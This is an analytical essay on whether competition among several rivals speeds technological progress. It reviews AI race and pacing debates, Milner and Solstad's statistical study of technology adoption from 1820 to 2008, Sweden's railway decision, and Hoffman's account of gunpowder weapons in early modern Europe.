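# Does AI development speed up when no single leader dominates? Evidence from past technology races and from AI

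## The claim and how it can be tested

Many scholars, officials and executives believe that technology advances faster when several rivals of similar strength compete than when one state or firm is far ahead. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence (AI). Economic historians have long used it to explain how Europe, with its small competing states, went from backwardness in the 10th century to world dominance by the 18th. In the debate over AI, people who accept the idea base quite different policies on it.

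The claim has one version about states and another about firms. Milner and Solstad give the fullest statement of the version about states in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that governments do more to bring in new technology when power is spread over many countries, and they find that countries have adopted technology faster in such periods since 1820. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, makes the more general point that world politics and the pace of technological change affect each other. The version about firms is that companies with strong competitors innovate faster than a monopolist does. Milner and Solstad call firms an "imperfect but still useful analogy" for states, and they cite research in which industries with less concentrated revenue took up new technology sooner.

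Evidence about races between governments is only weak evidence about races between firms, and vice versa. A government that falls behind risks attack or coercion and cannot leave the contest. A firm that falls behind can sell itself or change its business, and a government can change the rules it competes under.

### What people use the claim for

The claim's most familiar use is to defend a national lead. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects statements from officials and lobbyists who cite that race as a reason for lighter regulation. Among them is Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to outrace China and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports President Trump's version from September 2026 as "whoever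 wins AI wins". Some advocates of speed don't need the claim. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted to go as fast as possible "irrespective of anyone else", according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump has announced plans for new 'AI Force' and 'AI Czar'*. But if competition from close rivals is what speeds up development, a country that achieved dominance would lose the pressure that had made it fast, so the claim is a better argument for staying in the race than for winning it.

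Other people start from the same premise but want everyone to slow down together. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes "pacing", which means deliberately slowing capability work so that safety work can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" and asks AI companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The agreement matters because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would slow down only with some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Both companies were also preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gives them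 another reason not to slow down.

Critics see the proposed joint slowdown as a way for leaders to keep their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an outright race for market share is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning it at the time. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the plan an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology.

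A third group could use the claim to argue that merging the companies, or putting them under one owner, would remove the pressure to hurry. Proposals for public ownership come close to this argument without quite making it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects mainly to oligarchs holding what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction, rather than to the pace of development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both floated partial government ownership. A government stake in each company would not change the number of companies.

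### Rivals, polarity and concentration

A dominant leader (called a hegemon if it is a state) is a state or firm so far ahead that no rival can soon match it. Competition between two rivals of comparable strength is bipolar, and competition among three or more is multipolar. Concentration is how unequally capability is divided among competitors, and it is high when one or two hold most of it.

Measuring how concentrated power is often reveals more than counting great powers. Suppose two powers hold 45 percent of the world's capability each and ten small states hold 1 percent each, while in a second world the two powers hold 25 percent each and the ten small states 5 percent each. Both worlds are bipolar, but a small state's position is very different in each. A standard measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares, which is about 0.41 in the first world and 0.15 in the second.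 The system concentration index, which scholars of international relations use for states, rises with this sum and runs from 0 (all states equal) to 1 (one state holds everything). Milner and Solstad prefer it to polarity because polarity has varied so little over two hundred years that it misses most of the change.

The answer also depends on what one measures. AI looks very concentrated when measured by computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. In the quality of released models, the Chinese laboratories trail by only about seven months. For questions of pace, the most important measure is probably the number of close rivals, meaning competitors near enough in capability that any of them could take the lead with its next step. OpenAI and Anthropic were close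 rivals in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

### Four measures of pace

"Faster" can describe at least four things. Invention is making a technology for the first time. Adoption is the spread of its use. Release is making a product available. Measured capability is how well the best existing system performs on a test, whether or not anyone outside its developer can buy it.

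Only a handful of countries invent much new technology but nearly all adopt it, so findings about adoption apply more widely than findings about invention. Milner and Solstad cite estimates that the seven largest industrialized countries did about 84 percent of the world's research and development spending in 1995, and that foreign technology accounts for around 90 percent or more of technology-driven productivity growth in most countries. Adoption may also matter more for national power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues, in a book reviewed by the Foundation for American Innovation, that Britain rose more through factories, mechanization and a broad supply of skilled mechanics than through James Watt's steam engine. Chatham House, a London research institute, divides AI competition into races to reach the frontier, to spread the technology through the economy and to find applications.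 It expects China and smaller countries to do better in the last two than at the frontier.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose American laboratories keep training at full speed but hold each finished model for six extra months of safety testing. Releases would slow down, but capability inside the laboratories would not, and it could even grow faster if chips that would have served customers went into training. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese laboratories learn from American releases, so their capability would grow more slowly because they would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The difference between release and capability also affects existing figures, because Epoch AI dates models by public release. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead to account for models that companies keep to themselves.

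Progress in older races was easier to measure. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that anyone could count battleships, missiles or bombs, though a count doesn't show whether a navy can use its ships well. For AI, there is no agreement even on what to measure. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed tracking the perplexity of models after their initial training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

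### Why rivals might speed technology up, or slow it down

The usual explanation for why competition speeds up development is that competitors fear falling behind. New technology hurts people who own the old kind, and they lobby against it. A government tends to give in to them when it feels safe but overrides them when it feels threatened, as Stalin did in 1931 when he said the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up. The political scientist Mark Taylor uses the term "creative insecurity" for the condition in which dangers abroad outweigh the political damage from a fight at home. Something similar may happen inside firms, where managers hesitate to replace a profitable product until they expect a competitor to replace it.

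The prospect of a prize for arriving first also encourages haste. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that Washington believes whoever builds artificial general intelligence first will gain a permanent strategic advantage. Graylin doubts this, but if it were true, even a small chance of coming first would justify a great deal of haste.

Technology is also harder to block when many countries hold power. Milner and Solstad argue that when a few countries hold most of the power, they can coordinate to keep a technology from spreading, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology during the Cold War. With many powers, some country always gains by selling the technology, especially to an adversary's enemies.

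People who cite these reasons together tend to miss that they don't all support the same conclusion. Fear and the prize can each motivate a competitor with only one rival, and adding rivals makes any given competitor less likely to win. Only the difficulty of blocking gives a clear reason to expect three or more rivals to move faster than two.

On the other side, extra rivals shrink the reward for each. Take a prize worth 100 and an attempt that costs 30. Two equal rivals each expect to win 50 and come out 20 ahead. Five equal rivals each expect to win 20 and lose 10, so some of them should give up or try less hard. If all five go ahead anyway, they spend 150 between them on a prize worth 100, much of it on the same experiments. (Duplication is not pure waste, since when nobody knows which method will work, five attempts find a good one sooner than one attempt does.)

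Rivals also split resources into smaller pools. Each step up in AI capability takes several times the computing power of the step before. If the multiple were five, dividing one stock of chips equally among five laboratories would leave each one step behind a single laboratory that had the whole stock. That is a real loss, but it is smaller than losing four-fifths of all progress.

The last reason is copying, which may be the largest in AI. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. They train on the outputs of American models, use efficiency tricks that others have already proved, and buy training data after the price has dropped. ChinaTalk estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow. A firm that can get most of the benefit by waiting has less reason to pay to go first.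 But copying also spreads the technology faster, so it can slow invention while speeding up adoption.

Verbal argument alone cannot settle whether competition speeds up or slows down development overall. Some economists have found an inverted U, in which innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. Researchers also use formal models of AI races to study how the balance between these effects changes as more competitors join.

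### What a case has to show

Four questions bring out what a historical case can contribute.

1. How many close rivals were there? This needs two counts: the rivals who really were close, and the rivals whom participants took to be close. An imagined rival, one who in fact was far behind or not competing, can frighten a government just as well as a real one. A case like that supports the argument from fear. It does not show that spreading power over more competitors speeds anything up.
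2. Did the pace change when the number changed? A fast decade with five rivals proves little if the decade before, with two, was just as fast.
3. What else changed at the same time?
4. What happened to safety? Rivalry could raise speed and lower safety investment (the money, staff, computing power and time that go to testing and reducing harm), or it could raise both. Arbel and Tokson expect the worse outcome, because races reward speed and speed crowds out caution. Amodei thinks firms can also compete to be more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them, after which those companies took more interest in the practice. That is testimony from an interested party, but it describes a mechanism that one can look for.

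The third question is the hardest to answer. New rivals usually appear alongside wars and the spending that wars bring, and any of these could explain a faster pace. AI has the same problem now. Chatham House expects a more multipolar industry partly because defence spending has reached levels last seen in the early Cold War, with a growing share going to AI. If AI development then speeds up, the extra rivals and the extra money will both be possible causes.

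Scientific breakthroughs raise a bigger problem, because they can create rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering). Competitors who had only suspected that the method would work now knew that it did, and, according to Arbel and Tokson, they redirected their efforts toward it. China's DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. The breakthrough therefore helped create the crowded field of 2025, but an observer who saw only that field and its quick progress might conclude that competition had caused the progress.

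The choice of cases can also bias the answer, because people remember races that succeeded quickly, such as the one to the Moon. A contest in which several governments spent heavily and got nowhere is rarely remembered as a race. Even a sceptical piece such as Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) uses the nuclear arms race and the space race as precedents, and grants that both sparked innovation, although the victories didn't last long or mean much. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. A sample of famous races will make rivalry seem to speed up development, almost regardless of whether it does. The best remedy is to choose cases by the number of rivals rather than the result, and to include the slow years. Long statistical series do this better than single stories, but they provide less detail about each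 event.

### The objection that AI is not a race

Several writers reject the word "race". A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, finds the metaphor unsatisfactory because it implies a finish line, a winner and a loser. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, similarly criticizes the American government's idea of a "single finish line and a single victor".

Arbel and Tokson make the most developed version of the argument. Military AI has no end point like the Moon landing, which ended the space race. A lead would become final only if the leader used it to disable the other side for good, which means conquest or something close to it, and few people who talk about winning say they mean this. Knowledge also spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. So a leader who speeds up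 may speed up its rivals too instead of leaving them behind. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge advanced chip-making machines and stealth aircraft as exceptions. Leads there have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill that nobody can get from reading a paper.

Two developments have somewhat weakened the argument of their May 2026 article. In it, they accept that AI systems able to improve themselves might give the leader a compounding advantage, but doubt that the returns would grow fast enough. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation. Companies have also begun to guard their models against copying. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic said publicly that early evidence suggested its new safeguards cut the data that copiers harvest from its models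 by 90 to 99 percent, though it also expects attackers to find ways around them. Neither development establishes that a lead in AI would last, but they make the question more open than it was in May.

If the objection is entirely right, it removes most of the argument based on a prize for arriving first and undercuts politicians who promise a final victory, but the argument from fear remains. Leaders can fear a rival's next step even if no step is the last. Firms in ordinary industries compete for decades without a finish line, and they still hurry when a competitor gets close. Calling the competition a race may add to this fear. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, argues from Beijing that talk of a race is reshaping how both countries understand their relationship, and Arbel and Tokson worry that each side will see the other's spending as proof that the race is real.

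If knowledge leaks easily, a single dominant leader could speed up an entire field just by showing what is possible. Amodei concedes this about his own company, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Faster progress by followers is therefore weak evidence for the claim, since they may only be copying the leader. A leader that speeds up once a rival gets close would be better evidence.

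## How fast states adopted technology, 1820 to 2008

The most direct test of the claim about states is Milner and Solstad's article, published in *World Politics* in July 2021. It is about technology adoption, which economists had already noticed comes in waves. In some periods many countries quickly adopt many technologies at the same time, and in others adoption is slow nearly everywhere. Milner and Solstad try to explain these waves, not why one country adopts faster than another or why one technology spreads faster than another.

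### Why a government would let new technology in

The argument begins with people who lobby their own government against new technology. The government can satisfy them without a ban by restricting imports, granting a monopoly or setting a safety standard that nobody can meet. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. Milner and Solstad think a government will override the lobbies when it fears losing a dispute with another country.

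They turn this into a formal model. A government chooses how much to support a new technology, on a scale from 0 (it blocks the technology) to 1. Firms that dislike the technology offer the government money, votes or cooperation in return for low support, and consumers offer the same in return for high support. Then, with some probability, the country enters a dispute with another country, whose strength is random within a range. Each side can escalate or back down. If one side is much stronger, the weaker one backs down. If the two are close in strength, both escalate and are harmed by the conflict, and either could win.

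When a country loses, everyone in it loses, including the firms that dislike the technology. Danger abroad therefore makes the government see more benefit in the technology and makes those firms less willing to pay to keep it out.

The model represents concentration through the range of strengths among a country's possible adversaries. Suppose those strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the country stands at 50. If new technology adds 5 points to its strength, the country overtakes 5 percent of its possible adversaries. If they all lie between 40 and 60, the same 5 points take it past 25 percent of them. New technology is therefore more useful when countries are closer in strength. More disputes also become real contests, because fewer have an obvious loser. In the model, support for technology rises with the chance of a dispute and falls as the range of strengths widens.

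The theory is about close rivals, although a country in the model does not know in advance which of the others it will face. It also covers small states that have no hope of leading the world but adopt technology to avoid being coerced.

### What the index measures

To test the theory, Milner and Solstad calculate the system concentration index for every year. They begin with each state's share of the world total in six things: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. The average of the six is the state's share of world capability. With n states, the formula is then

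index = √[ (sum of squared shares − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n) ]

If five states have shares of 40, 15, 15, 15 and 15 percent, the squared shares are 0.16 and four times 0.0225, which add up to 0.25. Subtracting 1/5 leaves 0.05, dividing by 4/5 gives 0.0625, and taking the square root gives an index of 0.25. If the leader grows to 50 percent and the other four shrink to 12.5 percent each, the index rises to 0.375. If two states hold 35 percent each and three hold 10 percent each, it is about 0.31.

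The index is awkward for comparing one leader with several rivals. A low value means that power is spread fairly widely, but the strongest state may still have no close rival. The world with two equal giants (0.31) counts as more concentrated than the world with a single leader at 40 percent (0.25), even though only the first has a close rivalry at the top. When the leader shrinks from 50 to 40 percent, the index falls by a third, yet the leader is still more than two and a half times as strong as any other state.

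The small states raise a different problem. When the leader holds 50 percent, each of the other four has three exact equals, so by the model's logic each should feel a good deal of pressure. The model avoids this by assuming that strengths are spread evenly over a range, so a higher index always means fewer close matches. In reality, there are a few very large states and many small ones, and the link between a higher index and fewer close matches is weaker.

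Between the early 19th century and 2008, the index stayed between 0.22 and 0.42. No state came close to complete dominance in that period, so the results apply to moderate shifts in the balance of power.

### The results

Milner and Solstad measure pace by the yearly growth in a country's use of a technology per person, such as kilometres of railway or number of telephones. They took most of the data from Comin and Hobijn and added about 16,000 observations, mostly to extend the series past 1990. Their *Online Appendix* lists the twenty technologies, which range from ships, telegrams and tractors to cash machines, mobile phones and the internet. Milner and Solstad drop a technology from the data once its use starts to fall in the country that uses it most, so that a country that replaced telegrams with telephones is not counted as failing to adopt a technology.

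The main regression has 82,567 observations, each covering one technology in one country in one year. It controls for democracy, war, civil war and how near the country is to others that already use the technology. The coefficient on the concentration index is −0.336. At average concentration (0.28), use per person grows 4.26 percent a year. When the index is one standard deviation lower (0.24), it grows 5.6 percent a year, which is about 31 percent faster. Over twenty years, a country's use per person would grow to about 2.3 times its starting level at the slower rate and about 3 times at the faster rate. Changes of similar size in democracy, war or civil war have smaller effects.

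A second test averages all countries and technologies into one worldwide adoption rate per year, which leaves 188 observations. The coefficient hardly changes, at −0.352, and the index by itself accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in that rate. Controlling for the world's average level of democracy shrinks the coefficient to −0.225.

Milner and Solstad also look at which change came first. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values help to predict the other better than the other's own past does alone. At every lag from one to four years, past concentration helped to predict adoption, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration. As they acknowledge, this shows only the order of the changes, not that one caused the other.

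### Sweden builds railways

Milner and Solstad add the case of Sweden's first railways because the statistics cannot show what any government was thinking. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century. Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen obtained royal permission to build railways with private money in 1845 and again in 1847–48, but both attempts failed. Earlier public works such as the Göta Canal had been expensive and unprofitable. Large landowners feared that industry would weaken their political position, and some opponents argued that railways might spread cholera.

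The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and the Swedish parliament met in late November. A war between Russia and an alliance that included Britain and France made all of Europe less safe, though nobody in Stockholm expected an immediate attack. In that session parliament agreed to large public investment in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as minister of finance, compared railways to fortifications. The state put a naval colonel, Nils Ericson, in charge of construction and told him to plan the lines with defence in mind. The first lines opened in the second half of the 1850s, and by the early 1870s railways took almost 15 percent of government revenue.

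Milner and Solstad rule out the explanation that parliament had only just discovered that railways could move troops. Reports on their military use had circulated in neighbouring Denmark for two decades, and nobody in the Swedish debate disputed the point. Instead, defence had come to matter more. An appeal to danger abroad that worked in 1853 after decades of failure would support the theory even if Gripenstedt wanted railways anyway and picked the argument most likely to work.

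The case is much better evidence that fear speeds adoption than that spreading power more evenly does. Between 1845 and 1853 the index fell by a third of a standard deviation, or about 0.013. The main regression predicts that a fall of that size would add less than half a percentage point to yearly adoption growth, which is tiny compared with the effect of deciding to build a national network. Nearly all of the fall in concentration that Milner and Solstad report came before the war, though they describe the war as its cause. Parliament kept refusing while power was spreading out, and changed its mind within months of the war's start. The war might have frightened it just as much if there had been two great powers instead of five.

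### How strong is the statistical evidence?

The 82,567 observations make the evidence look stronger than it is. Every country has the same index value in a given year, so the data contain fewer than two hundred separate values of the explanatory variable. The main regression accounts for similarity between observations of one technology in one country from year to year, but not for similarity between countries in the same year. Similarity between countries is the larger worry because the theory is about waves that reach many countries at once. The margin of error is therefore almost certainly too small.

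The yearly test partly answers this. In the main regression, the coefficient is more than 11 times its standard error (the usual measure of how far chance could have moved an estimate), and a ratio of about 2 is the normal threshold for taking a result seriously. In the yearly test the ratio falls to about 7. But each year's worldwide pace is largely the same as the previous year's, so the 188 years provide fewer than 188 independent pieces of evidence. When Milner and Solstad control for the previous year's pace in the appendix, the coefficient drops to −0.066 and the ratio to about 2. This smaller coefficient measures only the effect in the first year, and a lasting change in the index also affects many later years. Added up over time, its effect is again about −0.35, so the estimated size holds up quite well, but it is much less certain than the main regression suggests.

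Over these two centuries, cheaper shipping, more schooling, freer trade or the end of empires could each have moved with the index and sped up adoption for reasons unrelated to fear. Economists usually control for worldwide changes by giving every year its own effect in the regression. Milner and Solstad can't do this, because the index has one value per year and the year effects would absorb it completely. Their main equation has no time trend either. Adding democracy shrinks the coefficient from −0.352 to −0.225, so controlling for even one trend can reduce the estimate considerably.

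Technologies also tend to spread fastest when they are young, so several inventions arriving close together will produce a wave of adoption whatever the balance of power. Milner and Solstad test this by controlling for the number of inventions per year. The coefficient in the yearly test is then about −0.2 when they count the twenty technologies of the main analysis, and about −0.1 in a version based on 104 civil and military technologies. Both are statistically significant, but the timing of inventions seems to matter a good deal.

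The index also drifts without returning to a fixed level, and a drifting series can easily seem related to another slow-moving one by chance. Milner and Solstad therefore use error correction models, which economists designed for such data. In these models, a lasting fall in concentration is still associated with faster adoption, although a one-year fall has no detectable effect at the level of individual countries and technologies.

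Causation could also run in reverse, with fast adoption spreading power more evenly. The index includes iron, steel and energy, and the twenty technologies include electricity production and two methods of making steel. When latecomers adopt these technologies, their share of world capability rises and the index falls. Drezner argues more generally that technology and world politics influence each other. Milner and Solstad have good replies to the narrower worry that adoption directly changes the index. Leaving steel and energy out of the index makes the coefficient larger, and calculating each country's index from only the other countries barely changes it. They concede that no measure of a state's power can be entirely separate from its technology, and that in the long run each probably affects the other.

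The table gives some of their other checks. Each row repeats the main test with one change.

| Version of the test | Coefficient on the index |
|---|---|
| Main result | −0.336 |
| Index calculated without the country itself | −0.317 |
| Index calculated without steel and energy | −0.382 |
| Added controls for population, democracy, the Cold War and the years after world wars | −0.318 |
| 1900 to 2000 only | −0.270 |
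| Minor powers only | −0.345 |
| Major powers only | −0.267 |
| Without communication technologies | −0.209 |
| Without transport technologies other than rail | −0.465 |
| Without televisions and cash machines | −0.404 |

The coefficient keeps the same sign in every check, which is reassuring. The last row, which leaves out televisions and cash machines, fits the theory especially well. Those technologies are of little use in a dispute with another country, so fear should do little to spread them, and the coefficient is about 20 percent larger without them. But all the checks use the same two centuries and nearly the same history of the index, so if some unmeasured trend explains the main result, it could explain most of the table too. No independent team seems to have published a re-analysis, although Milner and Solstad have made their data public.

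### Two weak links

The theory depends on an even spread of power bringing more disputes, and the evidence for that is weak on the measure closest to what a government presumably cares about, its own chance of ending up in a dispute. That measure is the share of states that enter a militarized dispute (a threat, display or use of force between states) in a given year. The index accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in that share, and the relationship is barely significant. The total number of disputes is higher when the index is low, and the index accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in it, but that total also tends to go up when there are more states in the world.

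The theory could still be right despite this, because governments may adopt technology to deter disputes, and the data don't record disputes that were deterred. Adoption is also faster in years when a larger share of states enter disputes, so danger and adoption are correlated. But the claim that an even spread of power leads to danger lacks support.

The other weak link matters more for comparing one leader with several rivals. In the appendix, Milner and Solstad try a measure that comes much closer to counting rivals. It counts the coalitions of great powers that would hold at least half of the great powers' combined resources but would fall below half if any member left. If one power holds 60 percent and two others hold 20 percent each, the only such coalition is the leader alone. Three equal powers can form three such coalitions, and five equal powers can form ten. The number rises when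 great powers become more numerous or more equal, which is roughly what people mean by multipolar competition.

In the large regression, more possible coalitions are associated with faster adoption, as the theory predicts. The yearly test shows the same relationship, but the effect falls to zero when Milner and Solstad control for either the spread of democracy or the previous year's pace of adoption. The share of capability held by the top four countries is a much better predictor, and its effect remains under either control. These results suggest that adoption speeds up when countries outside the top four hold more of the world's power. They offer much less support for the idea that it speeds up when more great powers compete.

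Those results also concern only adoption. In a footnote, Milner and Solstad report that they looked for a link between concentration and the invention of their twenty technologies and found none. Twenty inventions are too few to rule out a link. Still, the best statistical evidence for the claim does not support the version people usually have in mind, that rivalry speeds up invention.

### Threats to a single country

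Studies of invention have linked it to danger, but they compare countries rather than periods. Mark Taylor's *The Politics of Innovation* (2016) argues that countries do better in science and technology when external threats outweigh domestic rivalries, an idea he calls creative insecurity. In his view, the usual explanations, such as democracy, free markets, patents and research subsidies, fail because many countries have had them and invented little. His *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* (2018) lists twenty countries with strong, long-lasting democracies, including Botswana, India, Italy and Norway, that never became top innovators.

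Taylor measures innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them. Between 1975 and 1995, countries that faced more serious military threats tended to have higher innovation rates. He also places countries on a scale from mostly domestic tension to mostly external threat. Few strikes, low inequality, heavy dependence on imported food and energy, a recent history of conflict abroad and no recent civil war all move a country toward the external end. But small, well-run trading countries also tend to have few strikes, little inequality and large imports, and they might innovate for any of those reasons without feeling threatened.

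*Innovation and Threats* (2020) measures the threat to a country by the capabilities of foreign states whose foreign policies differ sharply from its own. This measure depends less on the country's domestic condition. Countries under greater threat innovated more, and the result held across several periods and versions of the test. These countries also tended to work at the frontier of defence technology.

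Neither study is about the number of rivals. Taylor's fastest risers since 1970 are Finland, Israel, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Finland and Taiwan each had one far stronger neighbour, and much of their rise took place during the Cold War, when global power was highly concentrated. If fear drove their rise, as Taylor thinks, a single powerful threat was enough. That supports the argument from fear but neither strengthens nor weakens the argument for many rivals.

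Governments must also believe the danger exists. According to research summarized in *Innovation and Threats*, Japan adopted railways in the 19th century and China did not because their governments saw the connection between railways and national security differently. The concentration index was the same for both countries in any given year, so it cannot explain this difference.

### Skills at home

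Jeffrey Ding's point about Britain's skilled mechanics is part of a wider argument about general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, which are used in many industries. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024), a review for the International Monetary Fund, summarizes the argument that countries rise when they spread such a technology across their whole economy, and that dominance in a few leading industries matters much less. Spreading it takes many people who can install, adapt and repair the new machines, so a country without the schools and training systems to produce such people may gain little even from its own inventions.

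Taylor denies that institutions determine innovation rates, while Ding puts educational institutions at the centre. This apparent contradiction arises partly because Taylor counts patents, which record invention, while Ding is concerned with adoption. They are also closer on skills than their conclusions suggest. Taylor thinks that countries catch up partly through networks of people who train abroad, visit foreign factories and bring home unwritten knowledge. The technicians Ding describes have much the same kind of knowledge.

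Milner seems to see no conflict between Ding's work and her own. In her endorsement of his *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, she accepts that ordinary engineers may matter more than heroic inventors when one great power overtakes another. Her argument is about why many countries speed up in the same years, and his is about which of them gain the most. The two would compete only if training systems could also explain the waves of adoption. That seems unlikely, because schools and apprenticeships change slowly and differ from country to country, whereas the waves reach many countries at once.

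## Gunpowder weapons in divided Europe and unified China

By 1800, Europeans controlled about 35 percent of the world's land, although Europe makes up only 8 percent of it. The Industrial Revolution had barely begun in Britain and had not reached the rest of the continent, so it can't explain most of those conquests. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman (2015) gives much of the credit to gunpowder technology, by which he means guns, armed ships and fortresses, along with the tactics, training and supply systems that made them effective. China had invented gunpowder and firearms, but Europe's many states kept improving them for longer. This is the classic example for the claim that rivalry speeds up technology. It concerns invention and improvement, and Milner and Solstad found no link between these and the spread of power among states after 1820.

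### War as a tournament

Hoffman, an economic historian, describes European warfare as a tournament in which the winner gained territory, trade or glory and the losers got nothing. Kings had learned from childhood to seek glory in war, and those of the larger states risked little personally if they lost.

In his model, two rulers each decide whether to pay the fixed cost of setting up an army and a tax system. If both do, each then chooses how much military force to buy, and his chance of winning equals his share of their combined force. Force costs more for rulers whose taxpayers and local elites put up more resistance.

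Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a unit of force costs each ruler 1. Each does best to buy 25 units, which gives him a half chance of winning and an expected gain of 25 before the fixed cost. If force instead costs one of them 4 per unit, he buys only 4 units against the other's 16, and his expected gain falls to 4. With a fixed cost of 10, he will not fight. The stronger ruler takes the prize without a war and, with no challenger, has no reason to spend more.

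Before the 19th century, most military improvements came from learning by doing. Rulers fought, and afterwards both sides kept or copied what had worked. Hoffman treats each unit of spending on a war as a random draw from a range of possible improvements, so there are no draws without a war. The best draw is available to everyone in the next war. If improvements range evenly from 0 to 10 percent, then on average one draw yields 5 percent, the best of four yields 8 percent, and the best of nine yields 9 percent. Extra spending therefore helps less and less, unless new knowledge raises the upper limit.

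Copying does less harm here than in an industry where firms pay for research in the hope of profit. These rulers paid to win a war, and the improvement was a by-product, so they lost little if an enemy later copied it.

Hoffman derives four conditions for sustained improvement. He considers each one necessary "with high probability", and the four together sufficient.

1. Wars are frequent. This requires a prize worth more than the fixed cost, and rulers who can raise resources about equally easily.
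2. Rulers spend heavily on those wars, which requires a low political cost of raising money as well as a valuable prize.
3. They spend the money on gunpowder technology and not on older ways of fighting.
4. They can easily adopt improvements, including those of their enemies.

A review in the journal Insight Turkey, also titled *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2017), quotes his conclusion that only western Europe met all four continuously from 1400 on. Its states were small and close together, so armies and gunsmiths looking for work did not have to travel far. Nuremberg's gunsmiths sold firearms to the king of France even after Emperor Charles V banned them from doing so. Taxes were also very high. In 1578 the central government took about 10 grams of silver per person in England and 17 in France, while all Chinese taxes together came to about 6. By 1776 the figures were 180 in England,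 61 in France and 8 in China.

The model has only two rulers in each war, so it explains why close rivals improve weapons faster than an unchallenged leader. It gives little reason to expect five rivals to improve them faster than two would, except that wars between other rulers produce more improvements to copy.

### Measuring progress from weapon prices

Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, estimates the pace of improvement from what people paid for weapons. If cannons become cheaper relative to a skilled worker's wage, then either the materials have become cheaper or the makers are getting more cannons out of the same labour and materials. Subtracting the effect of materials leaves the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined. The equation is

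ln(p/w₀) = a − bt + s₁ ln(w₁/w₀) + … + sₙ ln(wₙ/w₀) + u

Here p is the weapon's price, w₀ is the skilled wage, and w₁ to wₙ are the prices of the other inputs, such as iron, copper, wood and capital. Each s is an input's share of the cost, t is the year, b is the yearly growth of productivity, a is a constant and u is the error.

The method assumes that prices stay close to costs, which requires many small producers and open entry. Otherwise prices could fall because a monopoly collapsed, without any technical progress. Charles I granted English gunmakers a monopoly in 1631, but Hoffman finds that imports and village blacksmiths undercut it.

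The records rarely give every price for the same year, so Hoffman assumes the cost shares, with half going to skilled labour, and uses long-run averages for many input prices. Other assumptions about the shares changed the results by no more than 0.1 percentage points a year. As a second method, he compares weapons with spades in England and lathing nails in France, which were civilian goods made in a roughly similar way.

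| Weapon | Period | Yearly growth, from input prices | Yearly growth, compared with spades or nails |
|---|---|---|---|
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| English gunpowder | 1515–1791 | – | 0.8% |
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| French gunpowder | 1359–1765 | – | 0.3% |

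In most large industries before the Industrial Revolution, productivity grew by 0.1 percent a year or less. In French artillery it grew by 0.6 percent a year, so the same inputs produced almost seven times as much artillery in 1785 as in 1463. Growth was fastest in Frankfurt, where the price of early handguns implies a rate of 3 percent a year between 1399 and 1431, because metalworkers learned to make the guns with less copper. Frankfurt is also the only place where Hoffman had actual wages and copper prices as well as gun prices, so he did not have to assume each input's share of the cost.

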